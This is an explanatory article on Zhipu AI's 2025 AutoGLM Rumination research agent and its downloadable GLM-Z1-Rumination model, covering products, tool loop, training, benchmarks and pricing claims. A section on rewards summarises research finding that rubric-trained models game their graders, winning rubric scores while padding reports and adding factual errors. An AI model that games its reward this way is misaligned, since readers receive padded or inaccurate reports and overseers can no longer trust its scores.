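# AutoGLM Rumination: Zhipu AI's free deep-research agent of 2025

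## What was AutoGLM Rumination, and what did Zhipu release?

AutoGLM Rumination (AutoGLM沉思; 沉思 means "deep thought") is an AI agent that takes a question in ordinary language, browses the web for several minutes and writes a report with sources. The Beijing company Zhipu AI launched it as a free service on 31 March 2025. On 14 April, the company also published a related language model, GLM-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414, for anyone to download. Press coverage often conflated the two, which have similar names. Zhipu hosted the agent, which could operate a web browser by itself. The downloadable model cannot look anything up until its user connects it to a search engine.

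### The company and its rivals in early 2025

*China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race* (Mo and Goh, 2025, Reuters) reports that Zhipu began in 2019 as a spinoff from a Tsinghua University laboratory. The company develops the GLM family of large language models and offers them to companies, public bodies and individual users. In the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, Zhipu reported 2024 revenue of 312.4 million yuan, which was small compared with that of the American laboratories it compared itself with.

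The company has since changed its English name more than once. It adopted the brand Z.ai abroad in July 2025, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The share offering raised more than HK$4.3 billion (about US$560 million), according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm that worked on it. In July 2026 the company became Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to its notice *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026). Its Chinese name did not change.

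A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with mathematics, code and other problems that take several steps. Zhipu's 2025 reasoning models are named GLM-Z1. A *deep-research agent* searches the web over many steps, reads the pages it finds and writes a report with sources. *Open weights* are the numerical parameters of a trained model, published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Publishing the weights does not release the rest of the product, such as the website, the search engine or the software that controls a browser.

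Three other AI releases were in the news when Zhipu made its announcement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that, by DeepSeek's account, cost far less to operate than American models. OpenAI followed in February with Deep Research, for paying users only, according to the timeline in Caixin's *Chinese Startup Zhipu Takes Aim at OpenAI With Free AI Agent* (2025). In March the Chinese start-up Monica released Manus, a general-purpose agent. Manus still required an invitation code when the Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達 tested Zhipu's agent, and Mo and Goh put the price of Manus at up to $199 a month. Zhipu's agent was free and required no invitation code, and the Taiwanese testers found that a local phone number was enough to register.

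### One launch, two products

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, presented the agent in Beijing at a side event of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, according to Global Times' *Chinese start-up launches new AI agent amid sector’s ‘explosive growth’* (2025). *智谱发布全新AI智能体* (宋, 2025), a report on the live demonstration in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, describes an agent that opened web pages, gathered and analysed data, and wrote a report of some ten thousand characters. The agent could also try to earn money by writing. It looked up calls for submissions, wrote a piece to the brief and emailed it in.

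OpenAI had kept those abilities in separate products, Deep Research for reading and reporting and Operator for using a browser. Zhipu pitched a single agent that did both, with the slogan "thinking while working". Its ability to use a browser came from AutoGLM, the company's line of agents that operate devices through the screen, tapping and typing as a person would. Zhipu introduced AutoGLM in October 2024 and had versions for websites, Android phones and PCs by the end of November, according to a broker's note by the stock analyst Xia (夏, 2025), *智谱发布 AI Agent AutoGLM 沉思，将迎来智谱“开源年”*.

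On the same day Zhipu switched on something simpler in Qingyan, its chatbot. Song and Xia both keep the two apart and agree on the terms:

- The *Rumination feature* was a mode in which the chatbot searched the web while it reasoned and then wrote a long answer. Users had it on the Qingyan website, in the PC program and in the phone app, free and without a usage limit.
- *AutoGLM Rumination* was the agent with browser control. Zhipu offered it only in the PC program, also free, as a preview built mainly for research tasks. The company promised more abilities within two weeks, including a "virtual machine" version, that is, one that would work inside a simulated computer.

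Several English reports did not make this distinction. Mo and Goh wrote that people could get AutoGLM Rumination through Zhipu's website and mobile app, and TechNode's short launch item listed web, PC and mobile, but those are the ways to access the Rumination feature. The Chinese accounts are more detailed and make the distinction explicitly, so they deserve more trust here. 電腦王阿達 reached the agent another way, by choosing "advanced mode" in a Chrome extension.

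Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches AutoGLM Rumination* describes a demonstration in which the agent was asked to summarise the key information from the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum, where Zhipu was speaking. The agent browsed and analysed pages for several minutes, then returned a report on the forum's main technological achievements, themed discussions and resulting collaborations. Pandaily printed no extract and did not check the contents, so the example shows the form of the output but is little evidence of its quality.

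When testers at 電腦王阿達 tried the preview, it could do more than research. They gave it travel dates, a destination and hotel preferences, and it went through a booking site as far as the payment page, where it left the rest to them. Their article is undated, so they may have been using a version that Zhipu had already extended.

### Sorting out the names

Reporters differed on the agent's components and its name. Mo and Goh say Zhipu's own models power it, "including" the reasoning model GLM-Z1-Air and the foundation model GLM-4-Air-0414. Pandaily lists four components: the GLM-4 base model, the GLM-Z1 reasoning model, the GLM-Z1-Rumination model and the AutoGLM model. Caixin calls the agent itself GLM-Z1-Rumination, while Global Times calls it AutoGLM.

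Most of these accounts are consistent if the listed names are read as stages of development. Xia gives the same four names as Pandaily but puts arrows between them to show their order. Zhipu first trained a general model, GLM-4. Further training turned it into GLM-Z1, which reasons before it answers, and then into GLM-Z1-Rumination, which also searches while it reasons. AutoGLM added the ability to operate a browser. On this reading, Reuters named only the two earliest stages, and Caixin mistook the model's name for the product's.

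Zhipu's draft prospectus from December 2025 supports that reading. In it, the company writes that the agent's reasoning comes from the GLM-Z1-Rumination model and its "interactive operational capabilities" from AutoGLM. Zhipu also explains that GLM-Z1 is for problems with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics or code, while GLM-Z1-Rumination is for open-ended questions that require a model to gather outside information repeatedly.

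Zhipu says that a model called GLM-Z1-Rumination powered the hosted agent. It does not say whether the agent ran on the same weights that Zhipu published on 14 April, or whether it kept using one version afterwards. Results from either the downloadable model or the agent are therefore weak evidence about the other.

Reports from the event all put the launch on 31 March 2025. The MIT AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM* entry gives 22 March for the "reflection release" of AutoGLM 1.0 ("reflection" is presumably another translation of 沉思), but its date for the next version is also about three weeks off the one in the press.

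### What Zhipu published on 14 April

At the launch, Zhipu promised to open-source the technology two weeks later. Reports differ on how much it promised to release. Xia referred to the models and technology of the agent's "core chain", which could mean many things. Pandaily named all four components and said that Zhipu would open "these core models". Global Times, citing the company, said without qualification that AutoGLM would become open source.

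The release arrived on the promised day. Zhipu's repository page, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), lists six models, some with 32 billion parameters and some with 9 billion. Set against Pandaily's four components, they look like this:

| Component named at the launch | Weights published on 14 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| GLM-4 base model | GLM-4-32B-Base-0414 (the raw model before training for conversation); GLM-4-32B-0414 and GLM-4-9B-0414 (chat models) |
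| GLM-Z1 reasoning model | GLM-Z1-32B-0414; GLM-Z1-9B-0414 |
| GLM-Z1-Rumination model | GLM-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414 |
| AutoGLM operating model | None |

The names do not quite match those from the launch. Pandaily describes GLM-4-Air-0414 as a base model with 32 billion parameters. Judging by sizes and dates, it is probably GLM-4-32B-0414 under a commercial name, and GLM-Z1-Air may likewise be GLM-Z1-32B-0414.

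Zhipu released the part of the agent that reasons, but not the part that operates a browser. Someone who downloaded GLM-Z1-Rumination in April 2025 could build a research assistant with it, but had to supply a search service. The example in the repository is a request to compare AI development in Beijing and Hangzhou and to look at how cities abroad use AI in their administration. The files alone were not enough to rebuild the agent shown on stage in Beijing, which handled emails and filled in forms. People without the hardware to run the new models could try them for free on Zhipu's Z.ai website.

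Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, lists the Rumination weights under the MIT licence in *GLM-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414* (2025). This permissive licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the material, provided they keep the copyright notice.

Zhipu did later release a model for operating a device, but it came eight months late and was for a different device, the phone. *AutoGLM*, the project page by Liu, Qin and colleagues, dates the release of Open-AutoGLM, a phone agent with a downloadable model, to 8 December 2025. TechNode reported that the agent handles tasks such as ordering food and booking flights in more than 50 Chinese apps, including WeChat and Taobao, and that developers can run it on their own machines or in the cloud. The official model card, *AutoGLM Phone 9B*, lists the same architecture as GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which Zhipu released only in July 2025. The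 phone model is therefore almost certainly newer than the component that controlled the browser in AutoGLM Rumination, which Zhipu does not appear to have published.

### What became of the agent

Zhipu soon shifted its emphasis from writing reports to carrying out everyday tasks. On 20 August 2025 it launched AutoGLM 2.0, which Xu (2025) described for Yicai in *China’s Zhipu Unveils World’s First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants*. A user could ask aloud for 20 bubble teas from the nearest shop with a discount coupon, and the agent would choose the items, apply the coupon and stop at the payment screen for confirmation.

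AutoGLM 2.0 also used newer models, GLM-4.5 and its image-reading version, GLM-4.5V. It worked on a cloud machine, so it did not tie up the user's phone or computer. This setup resembles the "virtual machine" version that Zhipu had promised for April, but the resemblance is the only evidence that the two are connected. The MIT AI Agent Index found the web version free to use in December 2025.

After AutoGLM Rumination's successor appeared, Zhipu's draft prospectus still listed the agent in the "current portfolio", beside AutoGLM, and counted it among the products the company had brought to market. This is the latest firm evidence that Zhipu still offered it. It is unclear whether anyone can still use it in December 2026. Zhipu's models are now several generations newer than the ones it was built on. The newest, GLM-5.4, reached subscribers in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls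 out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

Use of the downloadable model is better documented and appears to have been very low. In the official collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-4-0414*, the Rumination model had 176 downloads, the fewest of the six models, while the small chat model GLM-4-9B-0414 had about 20,600. An April 2026 copy of the model's card, *GLM-4-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414*, shows 95 downloads in the previous month and no company serving the model through Hugging Face. These counts exclude downloads from other sites, including the Chinese ones where Zhipu also posted the weights.

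SiliconFlow and Featherless both sell access to open models that they run on their own servers. SiliconFlow's *GLM-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414* page listed the model as "Deprecated" in November 2026. Featherless still had it in its catalogue in May 2026 with the status "cold", which usually means the host loads a model only when a customer asks for it. Anyone who wants to use GLM-Z1-Rumination today will most likely have to download the weights and supply the hardware and the search engine.

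## How does the agent carry out a research task?

Zhipu published sample code and instructions with the weights of GLM-Z1-Rumination, so anyone can see how that model does research. The company explained much less about AutoGLM Rumination, the hosted agent. The best account of how it operates a browser is in a 2024 research paper.

### The search loop of the published model

A language model only produces text. To search the web, it has to write a request that another program carries out. In the sample code on the official model card, *GLM-4-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414*, that program is a short loop:

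1. The model receives the user's question, writes out its reasoning and ends with one *tool call*. This is a line of JSON, a standard format for structured data, with the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. The program cuts away the reasoning, reads the call and runs the tool.
3. The program adds the result to the conversation as an "observation".
4. The model takes in the longer conversation, reasons again and writes the next call.
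5. Once the model calls `finish`, the program leaves the loop and asks it for one more text, the report.

Zhipu's repository page, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series*, defines four tools:

| Tool | Parameter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | `query`, a text string | Returns search results |
| `click` | `link_id`, a whole number | Returns the page behind the search result with that number |
| `open` | `url`, a text string | Returns the content of any web address |
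| `finish` | None | Ends the gathering of information |

The `click` tool only picks an entry from the list of search results and does not press anything on a page. None of the four tools can log in to a website or fill in a form.

Zhipu lets developers choose the search engine behind the `search` tool, but they can't add other tools. The template that formats the conversation ignores any they add, along with any system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). According to the repository page, `search` can also use "a custom retrieval API", so the model could search a company's own files instead of the web.

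The sample code is incomplete, and anyone building a working assistant would have to write most of the surrounding software. Its search tool returns two dummy results, and its test question is an algebra problem that needs no research. As printed, the dummy search would crash because the code tries to join lists as if they were strings. The loop recognises `finish` only if the model writes the call in exactly the expected form, including the spaces. Otherwise, it treats the call as an unknown tool and stops with an error.

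### An example: Beijing and Hangzhou

The sequence below shows how the model might handle Zhipu's demonstration request, the comparison of the two cities with cases from abroad. The tools are real, but the queries and results are invented.

1. `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Beijing AI industry policy"}}` returns a numbered list of pages.
2. `{"name": "click", "arguments": {"link_id": 2}}` returns the text of result 2, an article that credits Beijing's lead to its universities.
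3. `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Hangzhou AI companies universities"}}` looks for the same factor in the other city.
4. An `open` call fetches a Hangzhou development plan whose address appeared on one of the pages.
5. `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "AI city government case study Singapore"}}` begins the international part.
6. `{"name": "finish", "arguments": {}}` ends the search, and the model writes the report.

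The agent chooses its third tool call based on what the second one returned. A chatbot that searches once and summarises the top results cannot adjust in this way, which is the main reason to put the search inside the reasoning.

By default, the template tells the model to reason in English and to search with English words, except for Chinese proper nouns. For a question about two Chinese cities, this could favour English-language coverage over the municipal documents that a local researcher would read first. Developers can switch both settings to Chinese by editing the template.

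### How much research fits in the window

The sample code sets a limit of 35 turns and starts counting at one, so the program runs at most 34 tool calls. The model can still write its report if it calls `finish` immediately after the 34th. Otherwise, the code returns `None` and the user gets no report, even if the model has collected plenty of material. The program could avoid this by asking the model for a report based on whatever it had found.

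The context window is often the tighter limit. The repository page lists it as roughly 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which must hold the question, the instructions, every observation and the report. The sample code also caps each response at 16,384 tokens, so the report and any reasoning that comes with it must fit within that cap.

If each tool call adds 3,000 tokens to the conversation, a little over 2,000 English words, then 34 calls add 102,000 tokens. A report of the maximum length brings the total to 118,384, which leaves nearly 10,000 for the question and instructions. At 4,000 tokens a call, the 34 calls total 136,000 and exceed the context window before the report begins. At around 3,300 tokens a call, the calls and a maximum-length report would fill the window.

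A list of search results may be well below that, but a long policy document can be many times higher. The sample code doesn't shorten pages or track the total, so a developer has to add both.

It is also unclear how much of that allowance the model's own reasoning uses. The sample code adds each full response back to the conversation. The model card *GLM-Z1-32B-0414*, for the sibling reasoning model, advises developers to keep only the visible reply, and that model's template removes earlier reasoning automatically. If the Rumination template does the same, almost all of the 3,000 tokens can go to web pages. Otherwise, they have to cover the reasoning too.

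Some commercial hosts offered much smaller context windows. *GLM Z1 Rumination 32B* (2025), a listing on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model hosts, gives a window of 32,000 tokens. SiliconFlow listed 33,000. With 16,384 tokens reserved for the report, either window fits about five calls of 3,000 tokens each, which is enough for a short answer with sources but hardly enough for the city comparison in Zhipu's demonstration.

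### How Zhipu trained the model

Zhipu started with GLM-4-32B-Base-0414, which it pre-trained on "15T of high-quality data", presumably 15 trillion tokens, including a large amount of synthetic text that demonstrates reasoning. At this stage a model learns to continue text but not yet to follow instructions.

Zhipu trained the base model further to produce the chat model GLM-4-32B-0414. According to the model card, Zhipu aligned it with human preferences, then used rejection sampling and reinforcement learning to improve its coding, instruction following and function calling. In rejection sampling, a model produces several answers and developers train it only on the good ones. Function calling is the ability to write valid tool calls, which the agent needs to start a search.

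Zhipu began training its reasoning model, GLM-Z1-32B-0414, with a "cold start", which usually means a first round of training on worked examples so that reinforcement learning does not start from nothing. Zhipu then applied reinforcement learning, along with more training on mathematics, code and logic. It also used pairwise rankings of answers as feedback.

GLM-Z1-Rumination then learned to search while reasoning, through what Zhipu calls "end-to-end" reinforcement learning. In this training, the score for the final answer affects every decision that led to it, including which searches to run. It is unclear whether the model passed through the GLM-Z1 stage. The stock analyst Xia's diagram of the launch puts it after GLM-Z1, while OpenRouter describes it as built on GLM-4-32B-0414 with additional reinforcement learning. Both can be true, since GLM-Z1 came from the same chat model.

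Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has claimed that agents improve as more computing power goes into their training. The documents published with the model include no figures to support this, such as the amount of compute Zhipu used or a comparison of versions trained for longer and shorter periods. Song reported a separate claim from the launch that the model gets better results by thinking for longer, which uses more computing power when answering a question rather than during training. That claim also came without figures.

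### What the rewards could and could not check

Zhipu describes its scoring for reinforcement learning in two ways. In the model card, it lists "multiple rule-based rewards". On the repository page, it says it graded responses by "the ground truth answers or rubrics".

These descriptions only partly match. A program can normally calculate a rule-based reward without judgement, for instance by comparing an answer with the known correct one. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and applying it to a long report usually requires a second language model as the judge. Zhipu may have used "rule-based" loosely, or the two pages may describe different parts of the training. The company has not published the questions, the rubrics or the judge.

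Ground-truth answers work well for questions such as the year in which a law took effect, because checking takes little effort and a fluent but wrong answer gets no reward. A comparison of two cities has no single correct answer to check against. *DR Tulu* (2025), which presents an open deep-research model, reports that most open deep-research agents were trained on short questions with checkable answers, and argues that this training does not carry over to realistic long reports. *RubricEM* (2026) adds that a report's quality depends on many connected decisions. If a report scores badly after thirty searches, the score alone does not show which decisions were wrong.

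Simple rules can also check a report's form, such as whether it has headings and citations, and whether the model made any searches. They cannot establish whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

Rubrics assess a report's substance more directly. For a report on Beijing and Hangzhou, one criterion might be that it compares public funding in the two cities. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a reward of this type. A language model scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and a weighted average of the scores makes up half of the reward. Format and citation quality contribute 20% each, and the use of search contributes the remaining 10%. A high score on one component can offset a low score on another. A report with half the rubric score and full marks for everything else gets 0.75, as does one with 90% of the rubric score, full marks for search, and half marks for both format and citations.

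Training a model with a rubric can worsen qualities that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training and found that the trained version won when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised padding, factual errors and irrelevant material.

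*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a fix for the same problem. Its method splits a response into small units, has a grader check the facts in each, and combines the resulting precision score with the rubric score. It uses a weighted harmonic mean, so a low score on either measure sharply lowers the result. With equal weights, a response that covers 90% of the rubric but is only 30% precise would score 0.45 instead of 0.9.

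All five works on rubrics and long reports appeared after Zhipu's release and concern other models, so they do not establish that GLM-Z1-Rumination pads its reports or gets facts wrong. They are still a reason to check its reports for errors and padding as well as coverage, because Zhipu has not said whether its rubrics penalised either.

### What AutoGLM adds: operating the browser

The published model receives web pages as text from a program, whereas AutoGLM operates the page itself by clicking, scrolling and typing. This matters most for sites that offer no public API, an interface that lets other programs request data. Pandaily names three such sources that the hosted agent could use: CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers; the social network Xiaohongshu; and public accounts on WeChat, where many Chinese organisations publish articles. It also says the agent could interpret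 both images and text on a page.

An agent that can operate a website can do more than gather information from it. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's launch story, the agent helped run a campaign on Xiaohongshu, gained followers quickly and received its first commercial payment, 500 yuan, the day before the launch. The summary does not say how much of the work people did, so this is weak evidence that the agent could earn money unaided.

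Testers at the Taiwanese site 電腦王阿達 saw the agent perform simpler operations. Their English edition, King of Computer Media, dates the article, *China’s Zhipu Qingyan AI Agent “AutoGLM Thinking” makes its debut!* (2025), to 2 April, two days after the launch. When they asked the agent to find recent reports about ChatGPT on their own website, it went there and typed the keyword into the search box. It crashed halfway through another task, which was to find hotels based on reviews and price.

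### The 2024 AutoGLM paper

Zhipu and Tsinghua University had described an earlier version of the browser technology five months before, in *AutoGLM: Autonomous Foundation Agents for GUIs* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024). That version divides the work between a *planner*, which decides what to do next, and a *grounder*, which finds the right place on the screen.

For example, the planner might decide to click "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right". The grounder looks at the page and returns the button's coordinates, say 823 and 684. A single model would have to produce those numbers directly. The researchers had found that existing models were better at planning than at locating elements on the page, and that most failures came from picking the wrong element. Separating the two tasks let them train the grounder on its own, with examples they could collect automatically in large numbers.

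They tested the idea by attaching their grounder to OpenAI models. With screenshots as input, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 18.2% to 27.3%, and the older GPT-4 vision preview's rose from 18.8% to 36.4%. With text input, GPT-4o improved less, from 14.3% to 18.1%. Even the best combination failed at most tasks.

The planner needed training of its own. Liu, Qin and colleagues first had a small model, GLM-4-9B, imitate about 1,000 demonstrations, which brought it to a success rate of 22.4%. A model that only copies flawless demonstrations gets little practice in recovering from mistakes, and by then the team had also run out of tasks. They therefore used a reinforcement-learning method named WebRL:

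- The system took tasks at which the model had failed and generated easier and harder variants of them.
- A second model, the critic, filtered the new tasks, and the agent practised on those that remained.
- The training limited how far the agent could move from its previous behaviour in each round, and mixed in selected earlier experience so that it would not lose old skills.

AutoGLM completed 55.2% (about 91) of the 165 browser tasks in VAB-WebArena-Lite, a benchmark with hand-checked answers. A second attempt raised the rate to 59.1%. GPT-4o completed 18.2%, but the comparison favors AutoGLM, which the team had trained in the test's own environment. The result is good evidence that practice on a set of websites makes an agent much better at using them, but weaker evidence of how well it would use sites it has never visited.

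AutoGLM's results on other tests varied greatly by task. On the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, it completed 96.2% of 200 test bookings, against 62.6% for GPT-4o. The team had written those tests itself, because an earlier study's set was not public, and had again trained AutoGLM in that environment. On Android phones, it completed 36.2% of the tasks in the AndroidLab benchmark and, as judged by people, 89.7% of common requests in seven Chinese apps. High scores on common tasks are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle unusual ones.

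### How the hosted parts fit together

Zhipu has not explained how it joined this technology to GLM-Z1-Rumination. The research model may have identified what information was needed and passed browser tasks to AutoGLM, much as the published model passes a query to `search`. Alternatively, a single planner may have generated both the searches and the clicks. Pandaily reported that the agent could interpret images, but the sample code for the published model handles only text, so some division of labour seems more likely.

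It is also unknown whether the agent still used the 2024 planner and grounder, which search engine it used, or how it kept long sessions within its context window. The MIT AI Agent Index, which mainly covers the later AutoGLM 2.0, lists the product as closed source and found no documentation for it on Zhipu's developer platform. In AutoGLM 2.0, the user could take over the cloud computer to enter a password. The screen showed only a much-shortened list of the agent's actions and none of its reasoning.

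The limits in the sample code therefore may not apply to the hosted agent, which may have allowed more or fewer than 34 steps. Zhipu could also have changed the number at any time without telling users.

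## How well did it perform against its rivals, and was it tested for safety?

Zhipu promoted its agent as more advanced than OpenAI's, cheaper than Manus and the first of its kind. The company does not appear to have published a test score for either AutoGLM Rumination or GLM-Z1-Rumination, and the main independent comparisons of 2025 included neither. The best-supported claim is about GLM-Z1-Air, the reasoning model that Zhipu compared with DeepSeek-R1. There is no public evidence that anyone tested the agent for safety.

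### OpenAI Deep Research

At the launch, Zhipu touted "more advanced capabilities" than those of OpenAI's Deep Research, Caixin reported. Two weeks later, Zhipu's model card, *GLM-4-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414*, described the model as "benchmarked against OpenAI's Deep Research" but gave no scores. The phrase is probably a translation of 对标, which Chinese companies often use when they position a product as a rival to another, whether or not they have tested the two.

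The result tables in *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* have no row for the Rumination model. The search scores there are for GLM-4-32B-0414, the chat model. Zhipu took nearly 500 questions each from the public sets SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. It gave every model the same basic search and click tools and averaged the scores over three runs.

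| Model, with search tools | SimpleQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B-0414 | 88.1 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 79.0 | 52.8 |

Zhipu's model led on SimpleQA and roughly tied with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA. With 500 questions, the choice of questions alone can move a score of 64% by about four points in either direction, so the HotpotQA differences are too small to rank the top three models.

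Most of the SimpleQA score comes from having a search engine. *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu's report on a later model, lists DeepSeek-V3-0324 at 27.7 on SimpleQA, apparently without search, 55 points below its score in the table. The table is therefore decent evidence that Zhipu's chat model could look up facts. A research agent needs that skill, but neither test requires a long report, and Zhipu did not compare its model with OpenAI Deep Research or any other research agent.

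Three outside studies tested such agents in 2025 but did not include Zhipu's. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a test of web browsing in Chinese, covered OpenAI Deep Research and products from four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Tencent and DeepSeek. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) used a language model to grade reports by agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. Google's agent came out slightly ahead overall, and OpenAI's was better at following instructions. *BrowseMaster* (August 2025) compared a new system with five commercial research agents.

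The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) credits AutoGLM Rumination with "superior autonomy in practical execution" compared with OpenAI Deep Research. It cites no test result for this, and its example websites are the same three as in the launch coverage, so the judgement probably rests on Zhipu's own description. The judgement also concerns only the product's ability to take actions on websites, which OpenAI left to Operator. Nobody seems to have measured whether AutoGLM Rumination wrote better reports.

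### The claims to be first

In a press release quoted by Global Times, Zhipu called its product the world's first agent capable of both deep research and practical operations. That is true if OpenAI is the only rival, but hard to defend if Manus, which came out several weeks earlier, is included. According to *Deep Research Agents*, Manus opens browser tabs, clicks through search results, fills in forms and downloads files, and also produces structured reports with sources.

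A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Manus browses in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the user's own computer. Zhipu's agent worked in a real browser, where it could use websites that the user had already logged in to. This is useful for someone who needs papers from CNKI, but it is only a difference in how the two agents reached the web.

Zhipu also presented its technology as China's first open deep-research tool. Whether it was depends on what "open" means. If it means open to everyone, Zhipu had an advantage over Manus, which still required an invitation. Free research tools already existed outside China, though. Perplexity, for example, had offered a limited number of free research queries since February. If "open" means open source, OpenManus is a counterexample, because Chinese developers published this imitation of Manus in March 2025, before Zhipu released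 any weights. However, OpenManus directs other companies' models, whereas Zhipu published a model that it had trained for research. Zhipu might therefore be able to defend a much narrower claim, that it was the first large Chinese lab to publish a model trained for deep research.

### Manus

Zhipu's agent was free, while a year of the top Manus plan would have cost $2,388 at the monthly rate that Mo and Goh reported. Free access benefited users, but it is not evidence of quality, and Zhipu did not promise that its preview would stay free.

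The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr gave Manus and AutoGLM Rumination the same task, making a game. Manus took 45 minutes and produced a playable but buggy game. AutoGLM Rumination delivered only code, which leaves someone who cannot program without a usable product.

36Kr's test was a single task, far from the research work for which Zhipu had mainly built the preview, so it does not show that Manus also wrote better reports. But it is relevant to Zhipu's claim to have joined thinking with doing, because making a game requires an agent to run its own code, see what breaks and fix it. *Deep Research Agents* lists executing code among the abilities of Zhipu's agent. If the preview had that ability, it still did not deliver a working game in the test.

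Zhipu's head of AutoGLM admitted that the preview had many deficiencies, which fits both 36Kr's result and the crash that the Taiwanese testers saw during a hotel search.

### DeepSeek-R1

Zhipu's most specific claim was that GLM-Z1-Air matched DeepSeek-R1 while running up to eight times faster and using one-thirtieth of the resources. Some of these three comparisons are better supported than others.

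In an independent evaluation at the University of Hong Kong, *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告*, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2025) tested 37 Chinese and American models on mathematics olympiad problems. Three specialists from olympiad training teams, one of them a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded the answers to each problem in random order. Few models could solve the problems completely, so the graders gave partial credit for correct steps and also scored each solution for logic and originality.

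| Model | Correctness | Logical coherence | Originality | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking mode) | 48 | 47 | 44 | 48 |
| GLM-Z1-Air | 27 | 31 | 22 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 | 14 | 22 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 25 | 22 | 20 |

GLM-Z1-Air did better than R1 in this test, which supports Zhipu's claim. But the margin should be treated with some caution, because DeepSeek-V3, the general model from which DeepSeek built R1, also beat R1, although R1 is the one trained to reason through hard problems. Either R1 was unusually weak on this set of problems or a gap of several points means little. The test also covered only mathematics. Zhipu made a more modest claim after the launch, writing in its April announcement, reprinted by Laoyaoba, that GLM-Z1-32B-0414 was comparable to R1 on "some tasks".

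At the launch, Zhipu had credited GLM-Z1-Air with both the eightfold speed and the low price. In that announcement, however, Zhipu split them between two of the three versions of its reasoning model, so a customer in April had to choose. Plain GLM-Z1-Air had the low price, while GLM-Z1-AirX could produce 200 tokens a second, which Zhipu described as eight times the usual speed. That implies a usual speed of about 25 tokens a second, so a 3,000-token answer would take 15 seconds instead of two minutes.

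Tokens per second depend heavily on the hardware and on how many customers share it, so the figure partly reflects Zhipu's servers. The time a user waits also depends on how many tokens the model writes, so a rival that produced them at the same speed but reasoned more briefly would have finished sooner. In a separate test reported in *大语言模型推理能力榜*, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues found that R1 took an average of 127.59 seconds per answer and wrote about 31 tokens for every token in the question.

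Sources disagree about what the one-thirtieth figure measures. Global Times, like Mo and Goh, gives it as a share of computing resources, but the April announcement gives it as a ratio of prices. Given the sizes of the models, price is the better reading.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only a fraction of them at a time, about 37 billion for each token. GLM-Z1-Air is almost certainly the 32-billion-parameter GLM-Z1-32B-0414, since Zhipu gives the same price ratio for both. It uses all its parameters for every token. (In *GLM-4.5*, Zhipu calls that later model its first mixture-of-experts model.) The two comparisons give very different ratios:

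- Storing the model takes about one twenty-first as much memory (32 ÷ 671), if both use the same numerical precision.
- Producing a token takes roughly 86% as much computation (32 ÷ 37).

The claim that GLM-Z1-Air used "one-thirtieth of the computing resources" of R1 is very probably wrong. It would have had to answer with about one twenty-sixth as many tokens as R1, and nothing in the launch coverage suggests that it did. Zhipu's model did have the advantage of being much easier to fit on a small number of chips.

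The price ratio is correct only for output tokens. JadeGate's *DeepSeek R1*, a page from a price tracker, lists R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. Zhipu's list price for GLM-Z1-Air was 0.5 yuan, or about seven US cents, per million tokens of either kind. This is close to one-thirtieth of R1's output price but only about one-eighth of its input price.

Research tasks use mostly input tokens. A task with 100,000 tokens of web pages as input and 5,000 tokens of output would cost about 6.6 cents with R1 and about 0.7 cents with GLM-Z1-Air, or about a ninth as much. The saving would be closer to the advertised figure for a customer who asks short questions and gets long answers.

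### The Xiaohongshu account

Zhipu also pointed to the Xiaohongshu account that the agent had helped run, which gained 5,000 followers in two weeks.

The demonstration is reasonable evidence that the agent could take part in a real task over days instead of minutes. It is much weaker evidence of how good the agent was at the job, since people may have chosen the subject or rejected weak posts, and Zhipu may also have tried other accounts that failed. A convincing test would start several accounts at once, run some with the agent and some without it, record every human intervention and report all the results. Even then, follower counts would measure popularity, and a popular post can be inaccurate.

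### What later models scored

Later results for other models on BrowseComp, a test of browsing agents, give a sense of scale. Its questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI, which created the test, reported 51.5% for Deep Research in April 2025. In *GLM-4.5*, published about four months after AutoGLM Rumination launched, Zhipu reported 26.4% for its new flagship model of the same name, compared with 18.8% for Claude Opus 4, 32.6% for Grok 4 and 49.7% for OpenAI's o3.

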